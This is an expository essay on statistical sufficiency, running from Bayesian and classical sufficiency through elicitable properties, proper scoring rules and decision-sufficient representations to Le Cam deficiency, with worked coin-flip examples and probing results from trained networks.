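A statistic can be sufficient under every prior without being classically sufficient. *A Bayes but Not Classically Sufficient Statistic* (Blackwell and Ramamoorthi, 1982) shows that classical sufficiency implies Bayesian sufficiency in ordinary measurable spaces, and gives a counterexample to the converse. The counterexample is a hypothesis test in which Bayesians can reach zero error but classical statisticians cannot. *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2020) works through a version of it.

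The data are one infinite sequence of letters, each either a or b. A state is a probability distribution over such sequences, and the task is to name which of two types it belongs to. The probability that the nth letter is a approaches 1 as n grows in an a-type state and 0 in a b-type state.

This is harder than it sounds, because the letters need not eventually all be the same. If the letters are independent and the nth is b with probability 1/n, the state is a-type, yet the sequence contains infinitely many b's. The probabilities can also approach 1 arbitrarily slowly.

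A Bayesian can use the prior to decide where to look:

1. Average all the a-type distributions using the prior, and do the same for the b-type ones. In each average, the probability of the wrong letter still approaches zero.
2. Choose positions far enough along the sequence that the average probability of a wrong letter is at most 1/2 at the first, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on.
3. Answer "a" if the letter a appears infinitely often at the chosen positions, and "b" otherwise.

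The probabilities in step 2 have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the chance of infinitely many wrong letters at those positions is zero. The answer is therefore correct with probability 1 under the prior.

A classical statistician needs one rule that works in every state, and no fixed choice of positions provides one. For example, in a b-type state with independent letters, the kth chosen position might contain an a with probability 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so a appears infinitely often at the chosen positions and the rule gives the wrong answer. A Bayesian who considered this state likely would have chosen sparser positions. Blackwell had already proved that no measurable rule, meaning one whose error rate is well defined, is correct with probability 1 in every state.

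To get a statistic from this test, suppose the data also include a label that correctly gives the type, and let T be the sequence without the label. For any prior, the sequence determines the label with probability 1, so the posterior is the same with or without the label, and T is Bayesian sufficient. T is not classically sufficient, because no single procedure reconstructs the label from the sequence in every state.

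Whether T is sufficient here under the decision-theoretic definition depends on whether we compare Bayes risk or the risk in each state. T has the same Bayes risk as the full data for every prior and every loss, but reading the label gives zero error in every state, and no rule based on T can match that. Blackwell's theorem therefore needs an adjustment when there are uncountably many states. Fritz and colleagues prove a version in which the garbling may depend on the prior.

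The counterexample works because a Bayesian rule may fail on a set of states to which the prior gives probability zero. This set depends on the prior, and no single prior gives every state positive probability. With finitely or countably many states, a prior can do so, and Fritz and colleagues show that the gap then disappears.

### When a single loss is enough

In the finite case, the decision-theoretic definition considers every loss, but a single loss is sometimes enough to establish sufficiency. A class of rules is *essentially complete* if, for any rule, it contains one that does at least as well in every state. If T is sufficient, the rules that use only T form such a class for any loss, under general conditions that include domination. Bahadur (1954), in *Sufficiency and Statistical Decision Functions*, extended this justification for using sufficient statistics to experiments in which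 the agent decides during the experiment when to stop collecting data.

Bahadur (1955), in *A Characterization of Sufficiency*, proved a converse for a single decision problem. If the problem meets certain structural conditions, as many estimation problems do, the rules based on T are essentially complete only if T is sufficient.

Estimating a number θ under squared-error loss shows how a single decision problem can require T to be sufficient. Suppose the rules based on T are essentially complete, and consider a prior that gives two states, θ₁ and θ₂, probability 1/2 each. If p is the posterior probability of θ₁, the best estimate is pθ₁ + (1 − p)θ₂, and any other estimate has a higher expected loss. Some rule based on T must do equally well, so it must give the same estimate. Since p can be calculated from that estimate, p depends on the data only through T. The same holds for every pair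 of states, so T is sufficient for each pair and, if the family is dominated, for all states together.

The argument uses three features of the problem: the family is dominated, any two states have different best estimates, and the best action is unique and changes whenever the posterior changes. Guessing the coin with an even prior lacks the last feature. The best guess is the same whether the posterior probability is 3/4 or 27/28, so the majority was good enough for that task. The majority is worse than the count for estimating the coin's probability of heads, with an expected squared error of about 0.0330 instead of 0.0301.

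Varying the prior can reveal differences that a coarse loss misses under a single prior. Mussmann (1988), in *Sufficiency and Jensen's Inequality for Conditional Expectations*, discusses an earlier result by Morse and Sacksteder that characterizes sufficiency, for finitely many states, by the best chance of guessing the true state. Suppose the heads-heavy coin has a prior probability of 1/10. An agent who sees the count should name that coin after three heads, which gives an error rate of 7.2%. An agent who sees only the majority should never name it, which gives an error rate of 10%. When one experiment is a statistic of the other, comparing how well they allow an agent to guess the state under every prior fully tests sufficiency, although comparing a single loss under every prior is not enough for arbitrary pairs of experiments.

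Under squared error, using details beyond a sufficient statistic can increase the expected loss. Suppose an agent estimates a coin's probability of heads as 1 if the first flip is heads and 0 if it is tails. For the heads-heavy coin, the expected squared error is 3/16. Averaging this estimate over all sequences with the same number of heads, k, gives k/3, which reduces the error to 1/16. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* (2003), another set of MIT notes, proves the general result for strictly convex losses, for which the average of two different actions is always better than a random choice between them.

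### The minimal sufficient statistic

A sufficient statistic can contain more information than necessary. The count together with the first flip is sufficient, and so is the whole sequence. A statistic is *minimal sufficient* if it is sufficient and can be computed from any other sufficient statistic, except on a set of probability zero. Bahadur proved that every dominated family has one.

With finitely many states, the posterior is minimal sufficient. Fix a prior π that gives every state positive probability, and let m(x) be the overall probability of observation x. Bayes' rule, rearranged, is

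P_θ(x) = [P(θ | x)/π(θ)] · m(x)

This is a factorization. The bracket depends on the data only through the posterior, and m(x) does not depend on the state, so the map from data to posterior is sufficient. It is also minimal, because the posterior can be computed from any sufficient statistic. Blackwell's standard form, which replaces observations with posteriors, is therefore as compact as a lossless summary can be.

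Cavalcante and Patriota (2026) show in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* that a popular textbook test of minimality can fail for continuous data. According to the test, T is minimal sufficient if it merges two samples exactly when their densities are proportional across all states. Their counterexample uses two or more readings from a bell curve with an unknown mean θ and a variance of 1. For each θ, they set the density to zero at a single point, which changes no probabilities, and they choose these points so that every possible sample is the zero point for some θ. No two samples then have proportional densities, so the full data passes the test, even though the sum of the readings is sufficient.

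Exceptions that are negligible in each state add up when there are uncountably many states, as in the Blackwell and Ramamoorthi example. The corrected test applies to a statistic already known to be sufficient, and compares densities over only a countable set of states.

### Summaries that stay small

The count of heads in a million flips fits in 20 bits, whereas the sequence takes a million. Whether such compression is possible depends on the family of distributions. In an *exponential family*, the density of one observation has the form

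h(x) c(θ) exp[w₁(θ)t₁(x) + … + wₘ(θ)tₘ(x)]

Multiplying the densities of n independent observations adds their exponents, so the m sums of t₁(x), …, tₘ(x) over the observations are sufficient, however large n is. For coin flips, m is 1, and t₁ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For a bell curve with unknown mean and variance, the sum of the readings and the sum of their squares are sufficient.

In the mid-1930s, Edwin Pitman, Bernard Koopman and Georges Darmois found that exponential families are essentially the only ones in which a sufficient statistic can keep a fixed dimension at every sample size. The online notes *Sufficient Statistics* state this theorem for smooth families in which the range of possible observations doesn't depend on θ. The theorem can fail when the range does depend on θ. For example, if readings are uniform between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest one is sufficient,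 although this is not an exponential family.

The Cauchy distribution, which has a single peak like the bell curve but much heavier tails, allows almost no compression. If θ is its centre, the density is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²). The likelihood of n readings is then proportional to 1 over a polynomial in θ of degree 2n, whose roots are xⱼ ± i, where xⱼ is the jth reading. Anyone who knows the likelihood for every θ can therefore recover every reading. *Minimal sufficiency and the Lehmann-Scheffé property* uses this to prove that the sorted list of readings is minimal sufficient, which means a sufficient statistic can discard only their order.

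This obstacle arises because θ can take a continuous range of values. If the centre can only be in one of two places, the posterior is a single number no matter how many readings there are, and that number is sufficient. With N possible states, N − 1 numbers are always enough. An agent with a short list of hypotheses can therefore keep a short summary of any amount of data, as long as the true hypothesis is on the list.

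### Sufficient for which state?

An agent often cares about only part of the state. Kolmogorov proposed a definition of sufficiency for this case. Under his definition, T is sufficient for a feature of the state if, for every prior on the full state, the posterior for that feature depends on the data only through T. Hajek proved that any statistic that meets this definition is sufficient for the full state, unless the feature is the same in every state.

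For the proof, suppose T is not sufficient for the full state. Then two observations with the same value of T have different likelihood ratios between some states θ₁ and θ₂. If the feature differs between θ₁ and θ₂, an even prior on these two states gives different posteriors for the feature. If it doesn't, take a third state, θ₃, in which the feature is different. The two observations must have different likelihood ratios between θ₃ and at least one of θ₁ and θ₂, so an even prior on that pair gives different posteriors for the feature.

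Suppose again that someone may have swapped the coin for the other one after the first of three flips, this time with probability 1/2, and that the loss depends only on which coin was flipped first. The later flips are then no evidence about the first coin, so the posterior probability that it was heads-heavy is 3/4 after HHT and 1/4 after THH, although both sequences have two heads. An agent that may have to consider a swap therefore cannot rely on the number of heads, even though the swap does not affect the loss.

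Hajek proposed a weaker definition of sufficiency for cautious agents, who judge a rule by its worst performance over the part of the state that doesn't affect the loss. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased three to one towards an unknown side, it is tossed three times, and the loss depends only on whether it is fair. The size of the majority, 3–0 or 2–1, has the same distribution whichever side a biased coin favours, so a cautious agent can decide from the size alone. A Bayesian who thinks a bias towards heads is more likely than one towards tails would also want to know which side had the majority.

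The loss may also depend on something outside the chosen state. Suppose someone offers a bet on whether the first of the three flips was heads. An agent that kept the sequence knows the answer, while an agent that kept only the count of two heads can only assign heads a probability of 2/3. The count is sufficient for the coin but not for this bet, which depends on the flips themselves. If the state includes the whole sequence of flips, a sufficient statistic must distinguish every sequence.

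## What a single fixed loss requires

An agent rarely faces every decision problem about a state. A spam filter, for example, has one task and one loss. A representation is *decision-sufficient* for a given prior and loss if an agent that sees only the representation can still take an optimal action after every observation, except possibly on a set of observations with total probability zero.

Sevetlidis calls such a representation "Bayes-sufficient", which is easy to confuse with Bayesian sufficiency. Bayesian sufficiency requires a representation to preserve the whole posterior under every prior, while decision-sufficiency only requires it to preserve one good action under one prior. Sevetlidis applies decision-sufficiency to supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. The unknown state is the label of an input, such as the species in a photograph, and the posterior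 is the probability of each label given the input.

For example, the majority of three coin flips is decision-sufficient for naming the coin when both errors have the same loss, but not under the 9-to-1 loss.

### The coarsest sufficient representation

Suppose that every observation has exactly one optimal action. If a representation gives the same value to two observations with different optimal actions, the agent will choose wrongly for at least one of them. If a representation never does this, the agent can determine the optimal action from its value. The coarsest decision-sufficient representation therefore groups observations by their optimal action. Sevetlidis calls this grouping the *Bayes quotient*. Every other decision-sufficient representation subdivides its groups.

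With three flips, an agent that must name the coin only needs to know whether the count is in {0, 1} or {2, 3}. Under the 9-to-1 loss, it only needs to know whether the count is in {0, 1, 2} or {3}. An agent that must be ready for both decisions needs the three groups {0, 1}, {2} and {3}. That is one more group than either decision requires alone, but one fewer than the four possible counts.

The grouping depends on the prior as well as the loss. If the heads-heavy coin has a prior probability of only 1/10, the groups for naming the coin become {0, 1, 2} and {3}.

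Keeping extra detail does not increase the loss. An agent that keeps the majority and the result of the first flip names the coin as well as one that keeps only the majority, and no agent can do better. Optimal performance therefore shows the least that an agent must have kept, but not what else it kept.

### Ties

When an input has several optimal actions, the representation only has to let the decision-maker choose one of them. Sevetlidis gives the example of one input for which actions a and b are both optimal and another for which only a is. A representation can merge the two because a is optimal for both. In general, all the inputs that a representation maps to the same value must share at least one optimal action. It isn't enough for every pair to share one. If three inputs have the optimal actions {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, any two of them can be merged, but not all three.

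Ties can also leave the problem without a unique coarsest grouping. Suppose an agent sees two flips and must say which of two coins produced them, with an even prior and equal losses for either error. After one head and one tail, either answer is optimal, so keeping only the first flip is decision-sufficient, and so is keeping only the second. Neither flip can be computed from the other. A representation coarser than both must give HH the same value as HT, because their first flips agree, and HT the same value as TT, because their second flips agree. It therefore can't distinguish two heads from two tails, and the agent has only the prior to go on.

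### Which property of the posterior?

Many losses score a number that summarizes a distribution, such as its mean. Statisticians call such a summary a *property*. A loss *elicits* a property if, for every distribution under consideration, reporting the property's value uniquely minimizes expected loss. A property is *elicitable* if some loss elicits it. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) uses this definition. If a loss elicits a property, the coarsest sufficient representation for that loss groups the inputs whose posteriors have the same value of the property.

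Four common losses elicit four different properties.

- **Zero-one loss** is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one. The expected loss of naming a label is 1 minus its probability, so the best report is the most likely label.
- **Squared loss** is (a − y)² for a report a and an outcome y. Its expected value is (a − m)² + v, where m is the mean and v the variance. Only the first term depends on the report, so the best report is the mean.
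- **Absolute loss** is |a − y|. Raising the report slightly increases the error for outcomes below it and reduces the error for outcomes above it. The two effects balance at the median. If a distribution has several medians, they are all optimal.
- **Log loss** scores a stated distribution by log(1/q), as before. Its expected value is the entropy of the true distribution plus the relative entropy between the true distribution and the reported one. The second term is zero only when the two are the same, so the best report is the whole distribution.

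A small example separates all four. A shop predicts whether it will sell 0, 1 or 2 bicycles tomorrow, and there are four kinds of day:

| Kind of day | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | Most likely number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Under absolute loss, the shop needs no information about the kind of day, because the best prediction is always 1. Under zero-one loss, it must separate D from the rest. Under squared loss, it must separate A and B from C and D. Under log loss, it must distinguish all four. Neither the zero-one grouping nor the squared-loss grouping refines the other, so neither loss requires strictly less information than the other.

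Two losses can require the same representation but different reports. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates an asset whose daily value is the square of a normally distributed variable with mean zero and a changing variance σ². One forecaster knows σ² and reports the mean, which is σ². Another always reports 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the first has a lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but a slightly higher absolute error, 0.97 against 0.96. To minimize absolute error, the first forecaster should have reported the median, 0.455σ², which gives an absolute error of 0.86.

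The forecaster had the information needed but made a mistake in the report. Anyone who keeps σ² can calculate the mean or the median, and each can be calculated from the other. In this family σ² determines the whole distribution of the value, so log loss requires no more information than squared loss. Log loss also requires no more than squared loss for any yes-or-no outcome, because the mean of an outcome coded as 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1.

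### Why variance is not elicitable

Some properties of a distribution cannot be elicited by any loss. Suppose a loss elicits a property, and two distributions have the same value r for that property. Reporting r then minimizes the expected loss under both. The expected loss under a mixture of the two is a weighted average of their expected losses, so r minimizes that as well, and the mixture must also have the value r. Gneiting credits this condition to Kent Osband, as do Frongillo and Kash.

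Variance fails this requirement because mixing two distributions with the same variance can produce a different variance. A day on which the shop is certain to sell nothing and a day on which it is certain to sell two bicycles both have a variance of 0, but an even mixture of them has a variance of 1. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives the general case: when two distributions have the same variance but different means, mixing them adds the spread between the means. Therefore, no single loss requires an agent to keep the variance and nothing else for every source of data.

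The variance can be elicited if the agent also reports the mean. Squared loss elicits the mean of y and the mean of y² together, because both are expectations, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) points out that the pair (mean, variance) is therefore elicitable too, since it carries the same information as the two expectations. An agent under such a loss has to keep the mean even if its user only wants the variance.

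Frongillo and Kash count how many numbers a loss-minimizing prediction must contain before the desired property can be calculated from them. For variance, the count is two, provided the numbers satisfy a regularity condition. Without such a condition, the count would be meaningless, because a single real number can encode an entire distribution in its digits.

Osband's condition is necessary but not sufficient for a loss to exist that elicits a property. With finitely many labels, zero-one loss elicits the most likely one if there are no ties. For continuous outcomes, no loss elicits the mode, even though mixtures of distributions with the same mode do not violate the condition. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* attributes this result to Heinrich.

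### One loss as demanding as all of them

A *scoring rule* is a loss for which the action is to state a probability distribution. It is *proper* if stating the true distribution minimizes expected loss, and *strictly proper* if stating any other distribution gives a higher expected loss (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

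A loss can be proper without requiring the agent to state its exact posterior. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) shows that any decision problem can be recast as a proper scoring rule. The agent states a distribution, the rule takes whichever action is best under it, and the agent bears that action's loss. An honest statement is then optimal, but so is any other statement that leads to the same action. If the task is to name the coin, an agent that says 3/4 when its posterior is 27/28 does no worse. Under a strictly proper loss, only the honest statement is optimal.

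The consequence for representations follows from the shape of one function. Let H(p) be the lowest expected loss when the posterior is p. For any loss, H is concave, and for a strictly proper one it is strictly concave. Suppose a representation merges two observations with posteriors p and q, which make up fractions w and 1 − w of the merged cases. The agent's posterior is then the average of the two, and

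H(wp + (1 − w)q) > wH(p) + (1 − w)H(q)

whenever p and q differ. The left side is the agent's expected loss after the merger, and the right side is what it could have had without it. A decision-sufficient representation for a strictly proper loss can therefore merge only observations with the same posterior. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a matching result that also covers representations with added random noise. The representation attains the full-data risk exactly when its best predictions agree with those from the original input.

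If there are finitely many states, all with positive prior probability, a representation that preserves the minimum expected loss for one strictly proper loss about the state is sufficient in the classical sense. By de Heide's theorem, it then preserves the minimum for every other loss too. For the three flips, keeping only the majority instead of the count raises the log loss from about 0.55 bits to 0.63.

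The claim that a single loss requires less than the posterior is therefore true of zero-one loss and false of log loss. But even log loss requires the posterior only for the quantity it scores. Suppose the drawer also holds a fair coin, each of the three coins is equally likely, and the number of flips varies. After either HT or HHTT, the next flip is equally likely to be heads or tails, so an agent scored by log loss only on the next flip can merge the two records. An agent scored by log loss on which coin it is must keep them separate, because the probability of the fair coin is 0.40 after HT and 0.47 after HHTT.

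### Three yes-or-no questions

A short list of decisions can also stand in for all decisions. In *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, Sharma (2026) considers yes-or-no problems in which an agent should act only if the probability of some event is at least a threshold t. The loss is t for acting when the event doesn't happen and 1 − t for failing to act when it does. With t = 0.9, the losses are 0.9 and 0.1, which is the 9-to-1 loss divided by ten.

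Let the event be that the coin is heads-heavy, and let the agent face three such problems, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9:

| Heads in three flips | Posterior for θ = 3/4 | Act at 0.1? | Act at 0.5? | Act at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | No | No | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.96 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No two rows have the same answers, so a representation that is good enough for all three problems must distinguish all four counts, which makes it sufficient for every decision about the coin. Keeping only the majority loses nothing at the middle threshold but adds about 0.014 to the expected loss at each of the other two.

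An agent that must answer all three questions at once, with its losses added together, faces a single decision problem with eight possible actions. The coarsest sufficient representation for this problem is the count, so the number of problems isn't what matters here.

Three thresholds are enough because there are four posteriors and one threshold lies in each gap. A few decisions can force an agent to keep everything relevant to a state, but only if their thresholds separate the posteriors, which depend on the experiment and the prior. With five flips there are six posteriors, and the three problems no longer separate four heads (0.964) from five (0.996). With three flips and a prior of 1/10 on the heads-heavy coin, the posteriors for zero and one head are both below 0.1, so the agent can merge those two counts.

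Strictly proper losses put some weight everywhere. For a yes-or-no event, Sharma writes the excess loss of stating q when the true probability is p as

∫ |t − p| w(t) dt

where t runs over the thresholds between p and q. The excess cost of the wrong decision at threshold t is |t − p|, and w(t) is the weight that the loss gives to that threshold. If every interval of thresholds has positive weight, any misstatement costs something and the loss is strictly proper. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss has the weight 1/[t(1 − t)], which is largest near 0 and 1, so it emphasizes what *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes as rare but high-consequence decisions.

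With more than two outcomes, a decision can depend on a quantity instead of a threshold. *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) describes a retailer who buys stock at a price c per unit and sells it at a price of 1. One more unit is worth buying if its probability of selling is above c, so for a fixed c the retailer needs only one quantile of demand. If c can take any value between 0 and 1, the retailer needs every quantile, and therefore the whole distribution.

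Other families of losses fall in between. Gopalan and colleagues note that for the losses (y − t)², (y − t)⁴ and so on up to an even power p, the first p moments of y (the averages of y, y² and so on up to yᵖ) are enough. This is because expanding (y − t)ᵖ gives only powers of y up to p.

All strictly proper losses require the same ideal representation, but they can lead to different compromises in a model that can't reach the true posterior. Sharma fitted a simple logistic model to 1,500 synthetic examples, 20 times, under several losses, and measured the cost of the resulting decisions for the worst of three distributions of thresholds. When the model could represent the true probabilities, log loss gave a slightly lower average excess cost than the Brier score, 0.00027 against 0.00032. When the true probabilities had curves that the model could not represent, the order reversed, with 0.0177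 for log loss and 0.0170 for the Brier score.

### What trained networks keep

Sevetlidis tested how far the theory describes learned representations, starting with a case simple enough to calculate exactly. A hidden sign S determines which of two labels is more likely, and a hidden strength T, from 1 to 5, determines by how much. If S is positive, the probability of label 1 is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, depending on T. If S is negative, it is 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 or 0.05. The ten combinations of S and T are equally likely. A third variable, U, has seven values and is irrelevant to the label.

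| What the representation keeps | Error rate | Log loss (natural logarithms) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.188 |
| S and T | 0.25 | 0.504 | 0.168 |
| S, T and U | 0.25 | 0.504 | 0.168 |

The sign alone is decision-sufficient for naming the label but not for log loss or the Brier score, because an agent that knows only the sign has to state a probability of 0.75 or 0.25 every time. Keeping the irrelevant detail U makes no difference when the agent knows the exact probabilities. When Sevetlidis estimated them from 10,000 examples instead, keeping U raised the log loss from 0.504 to 0.507, because the same data had to cover 70 combinations instead of ten.

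In the second experiment, neural networks learned the representation from noisy continuous inputs, in which S was easy to detect and T was harder. Some networks learned to output the more likely label, which requires only S, while others learned to output its probability, which requires all ten combinations. Each kind was trained both with a tight bottleneck that limited how much could reach the output and with a wider representation. After training, Sevetlidis froze the networks and trained separate classifiers, called *probes*, to recover the hidden variables from the representations. Figures are averages over 30 random seeds.

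| Training target | Representation | S recovered | S and T both recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Tight | 100% | 21% |
| Label | Wide | 100% | 37% |
| Probability | Tight | 99.9% | 48% |
| Probability | Wide | 100% | 58% |
| None (random weights) | Wide | 86% | 32% |

A probe that had access only to the sign and guessed the strength would identify the right combination 20% of the time. Probe accuracy on the tight label-trained network is close to that, so the network kept little beyond the coarsest sufficient representation. The wide label-trained network kept considerably more, although its loss did not reward doing so. The untrained network also kept more of the fine detail than the tight label-trained one, because a random transformation preserves some of the information in its input. Finding the strength in a representation is therefore not evidence that the task required it.

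The ten combinations weren't fully recoverable from the networks trained on probabilities. Noise in the inputs may limit recovery, and a probe can also miss information that is present in a form it cannot decode.

The third experiment used wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. Sevetlidis selected 277 species from 106 genera and 40 families, with 30 training images per species. The networks were versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, already trained on the general image collection ImageNet. Each then learned to identify the family, the genus or the species, using a representation of either 512 numbers (wide) or 64 (narrow). Sevetlidis used linear probes to try to recover all three labels from each network. The results are accuracies averaged over five seeds.

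| Training target | Representation | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Narrow | 0.823 | 0.517 | 0.315 |
| Family | Wide | 0.789 | 0.618 | 0.429 |
| Genus | Wide | 0.772 | 0.699 | 0.491 |
| Species | Narrow | 0.769 | 0.666 | 0.515 |
| Species | Wide | 0.781 | 0.677 | 0.542 |
| ImageNet only | Wide | 0.746 | 0.624 | 0.462 |

Species recovery rises from 0.315 for the narrow family network to 0.542 for the wide species network. Before any training on the iNaturalist labels, a probe could identify the species from the network's representation 46% of the time (last row). Training on families reduced that figure slightly in the wide network and sharply in the narrow one. Even the narrow network kept more information about species than its task required, since choosing at random among the species of the correct family would succeed only 14% of the time.

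These results fit the theory but test it only loosely. The experiment changes the label that the network must predict, while the theory is mainly about different losses for the same label. Checking which of these representations is decision-sufficient would require the true label probabilities for a photograph, which are unknown. The family networks are about 82% accurate on their own task and may well fall short of the optimum. Sevetlidis's definition makes no allowance for small shortfalls, and the paper does not establish how a small excess loss relates to a partial loss of the required grouping.

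## Approximate sufficiency and Le Cam's deficiency

A tiny change in the probabilities can make a sufficient statistic insufficient. Suppose the heads-heavy coin lands heads with probability 0.751 instead of 0.75 on its first flip, and everything else stays the same. With an even prior, the posterior probability of that coin is then 0.7502 after HHT and 0.7492 after THH. The order of the flips is now evidence, so the count of heads is no longer sufficient. A sufficient statistic has to record the first flip separately from the number of heads in the other two, which takes six values instead of four.

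Blackwell's theorem implies that an agent that keeps only the count must do worse on some decision, but it doesn't quantify how much worse. In 1964 the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of this difference, called *deficiency*.

### Simulating one experiment with another

The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event.

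Let P and Q be two experiments about the same state θ. An agent that has only an observation from P can try to imitate one from Q by garbling it with some table K. The deficiency of P with respect to Q is the error of the best imitation, measured in the state where that imitation is worst:

δ(P, Q) = min_K max_θ TV(K P_θ, Q_θ)

Here K P_θ is the distribution of the imitation when the state is θ. For finite experiments, the deficiency is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P.

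*Le Cam Distortion* (2025) stresses that deficiency depends on the order of the two experiments. The count of heads has zero deficiency with respect to the majority, because the count determines the majority, but the majority has positive deficiency with respect to the count. The *Le Cam distance* between the experiments is the larger of the two deficiencies.

*On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) lists two properties that make deficiency robust to small changes. Deficiency obeys the triangle inequality, so the error of a chain of simulations is at most the sum of the errors at each step. It is also at most the largest total variation distance between the two experiments across all states. This distance is 0.001 between the original coin experiment and the one with the altered first flip. An agent with the count of the altered flips can treat it as a count of the original flips (error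 0.001), rebuild an original sequence from it (no error), and use that sequence in place of an altered one (error 0.001). The count's deficiency is therefore at most 0.002, even though the count is not sufficient.

### The randomization theorem

Le Cam's *randomization theorem* connects the simulation error to decisions. For finite experiments, these two statements are equivalent:

1. The deficiency of P with respect to Q is at most ε.
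2. For every loss between 0 and 1 and every rule that uses Q, some rule that uses P has an expected loss at most ε higher in every state.

The survey *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* presents the second statement as the meaning of deficiency. The most an agent can lose depends on the scale of the loss, and is 1,000ε if losses run from 0 to 1,000.

The first statement implies the second because the agent can simulate an observation from Q and apply the rule to it. The simulated observation's distribution is within ε of the right one in total variation, and applying a rule cannot increase that distance. The resulting distributions over actions are therefore also within ε of each other, so the expected values of any loss between 0 and 1 differ by at most ε.

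Van Rooyen proves the other direction with a minimax argument, in a version that averages over a fixed prior. Let the rule for Q report the observation. The second statement allows the agent to choose a different imitation for each loss. By the reasoning in Börgers's two-player game, the agent can then also commit to a single imitation that is within ε for every loss. The loss that best separates the imitation's distribution from Q's is 1 on the observations that the imitation produces too often and 0 elsewhere. Its expected values under the two distributions differ by exactly their total variation distance, so the single imitation has an error of at most ε. With ε = 0, the argument proves Blackwell's theorem.

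### How deficient is the majority?

For finite tables, linear programming can find the best simulation. In van Rooyen's version, which uses a fixed prior, the unknowns are the entries of K and a bound on each absolute difference. The worst-case version has one more unknown, for the largest error across the states.

An agent knows only the majority of three flips and has to simulate the number of heads. The obvious method is to choose two or three heads with equal probability after a majority of heads, and zero or one after a majority of tails. This has an error of 1/16 because the majority is sometimes misleading. When the heads-heavy coin gives a majority of tails, it rarely gives three tails, but the simulation produces three tails half the time.

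The best simulation names extreme results less often. After a majority of heads, it names three heads with probability 7/16, two heads with probability 171/352 and one head with probability 27/352. After a majority of tails, it does the same with heads and tails swapped. For the heads-heavy coin, the results are:

| Heads | Real probability | Simulated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/512 | 35/512 |
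| 1 | 72/512 | 72/512 |
| 2 | 216/512 | 216/512 |
| 3 | 216/512 | 189/512 |

The simulation makes the probability of zero heads too high by 27/512 and the probability of three heads too low by the same amount. The total variation distance is therefore 27/512, or about 0.053. By symmetry, the distance is the same for the other coin.

A decision problem proves that no simulation does better. The agent must name the coin, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, or decline to answer at a loss of 5/32. With only the majority, the chance of error is 5/32 whichever side won, so naming the coin and declining are equally good and the Bayes risk is 5/32, or 80/512. With the count, the agent names the coin after a 3–0 result, when the chance of error is 1/28, and declines after a 2–1 result, when it is 1/4. Its risk is

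7/16 × 1/28 + 9/16 × 5/32 = 53/512

The gap is 27/512. By the randomization theorem, a simulation with a smaller error would have made the gap smaller.

Other losses give smaller gaps. If the agent can't decline, the gap is zero. The 9-to-1 loss had a gap of 9/64, which becomes 1/64 when all losses are divided by 9 to fit between 0 and 1. Keeping only the majority therefore raises the agent's expected loss by at most about 5% of the largest possible loss, whatever decision about the coin it faces.

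### From lost information to lost decisions

Finding the best simulation can be hard, but a bound based on mutual information doesn't require finding it. Let T be a representation of the data X, and fix a prior over states. An agent that knows only the value t can draw simulated data from P(x | t), the distribution of the data given t averaged over states, and then act as if the data were real.

1. In state θ, the real data have distribution P(x | θ, t). For a loss between 0 and 1, the imitation adds at most the total variation distance between P(x | θ, t) and P(x | t).
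2. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the relative entropy, measured in *nats*. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.
3. Averaging over θ and t, the mean of the square roots is at most the square root of the mean. The mean relative entropy is I(θ; X | T), the information that the data add about the state once T is known.

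Hence, for any loss between 0 and 1,

excess Bayes risk ≤ √( I(θ; X | T) / 2 )

Keeping the majority instead of the count loses 0.072 bits, or 0.050 nats. The bound is then 0.158, three times the true maximum of 0.053.

For small losses of information, the square root makes the bound weak, but no better general bound of this form exists. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a signal is right 51% of the time. The signal carries about 0.0003 bits, or 0.0002 nats, so the bound for an agent that discards it is √0.0001, or 0.01. Discarding the signal raises the error rate from 49% to 50%, an increase of exactly 0.01. If a wrong guess costs $1 million, discarding the signal costs $10,000 per decision on average.

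Information and deficiency can also rank losses in opposite orders. In each row of this table, all states are equally likely and the agent discards the whole signal.

| Discarded signal | Information lost | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Two states; right 51% of the time | 0.0003 bits | 0.010 |
| Two states; reveals the state 1% of the time, otherwise blank | 0.010 bits | 0.005 |
| 2²⁰ states; reveals the state 1% of the time, otherwise blank | 0.200 bits | 0.010 |

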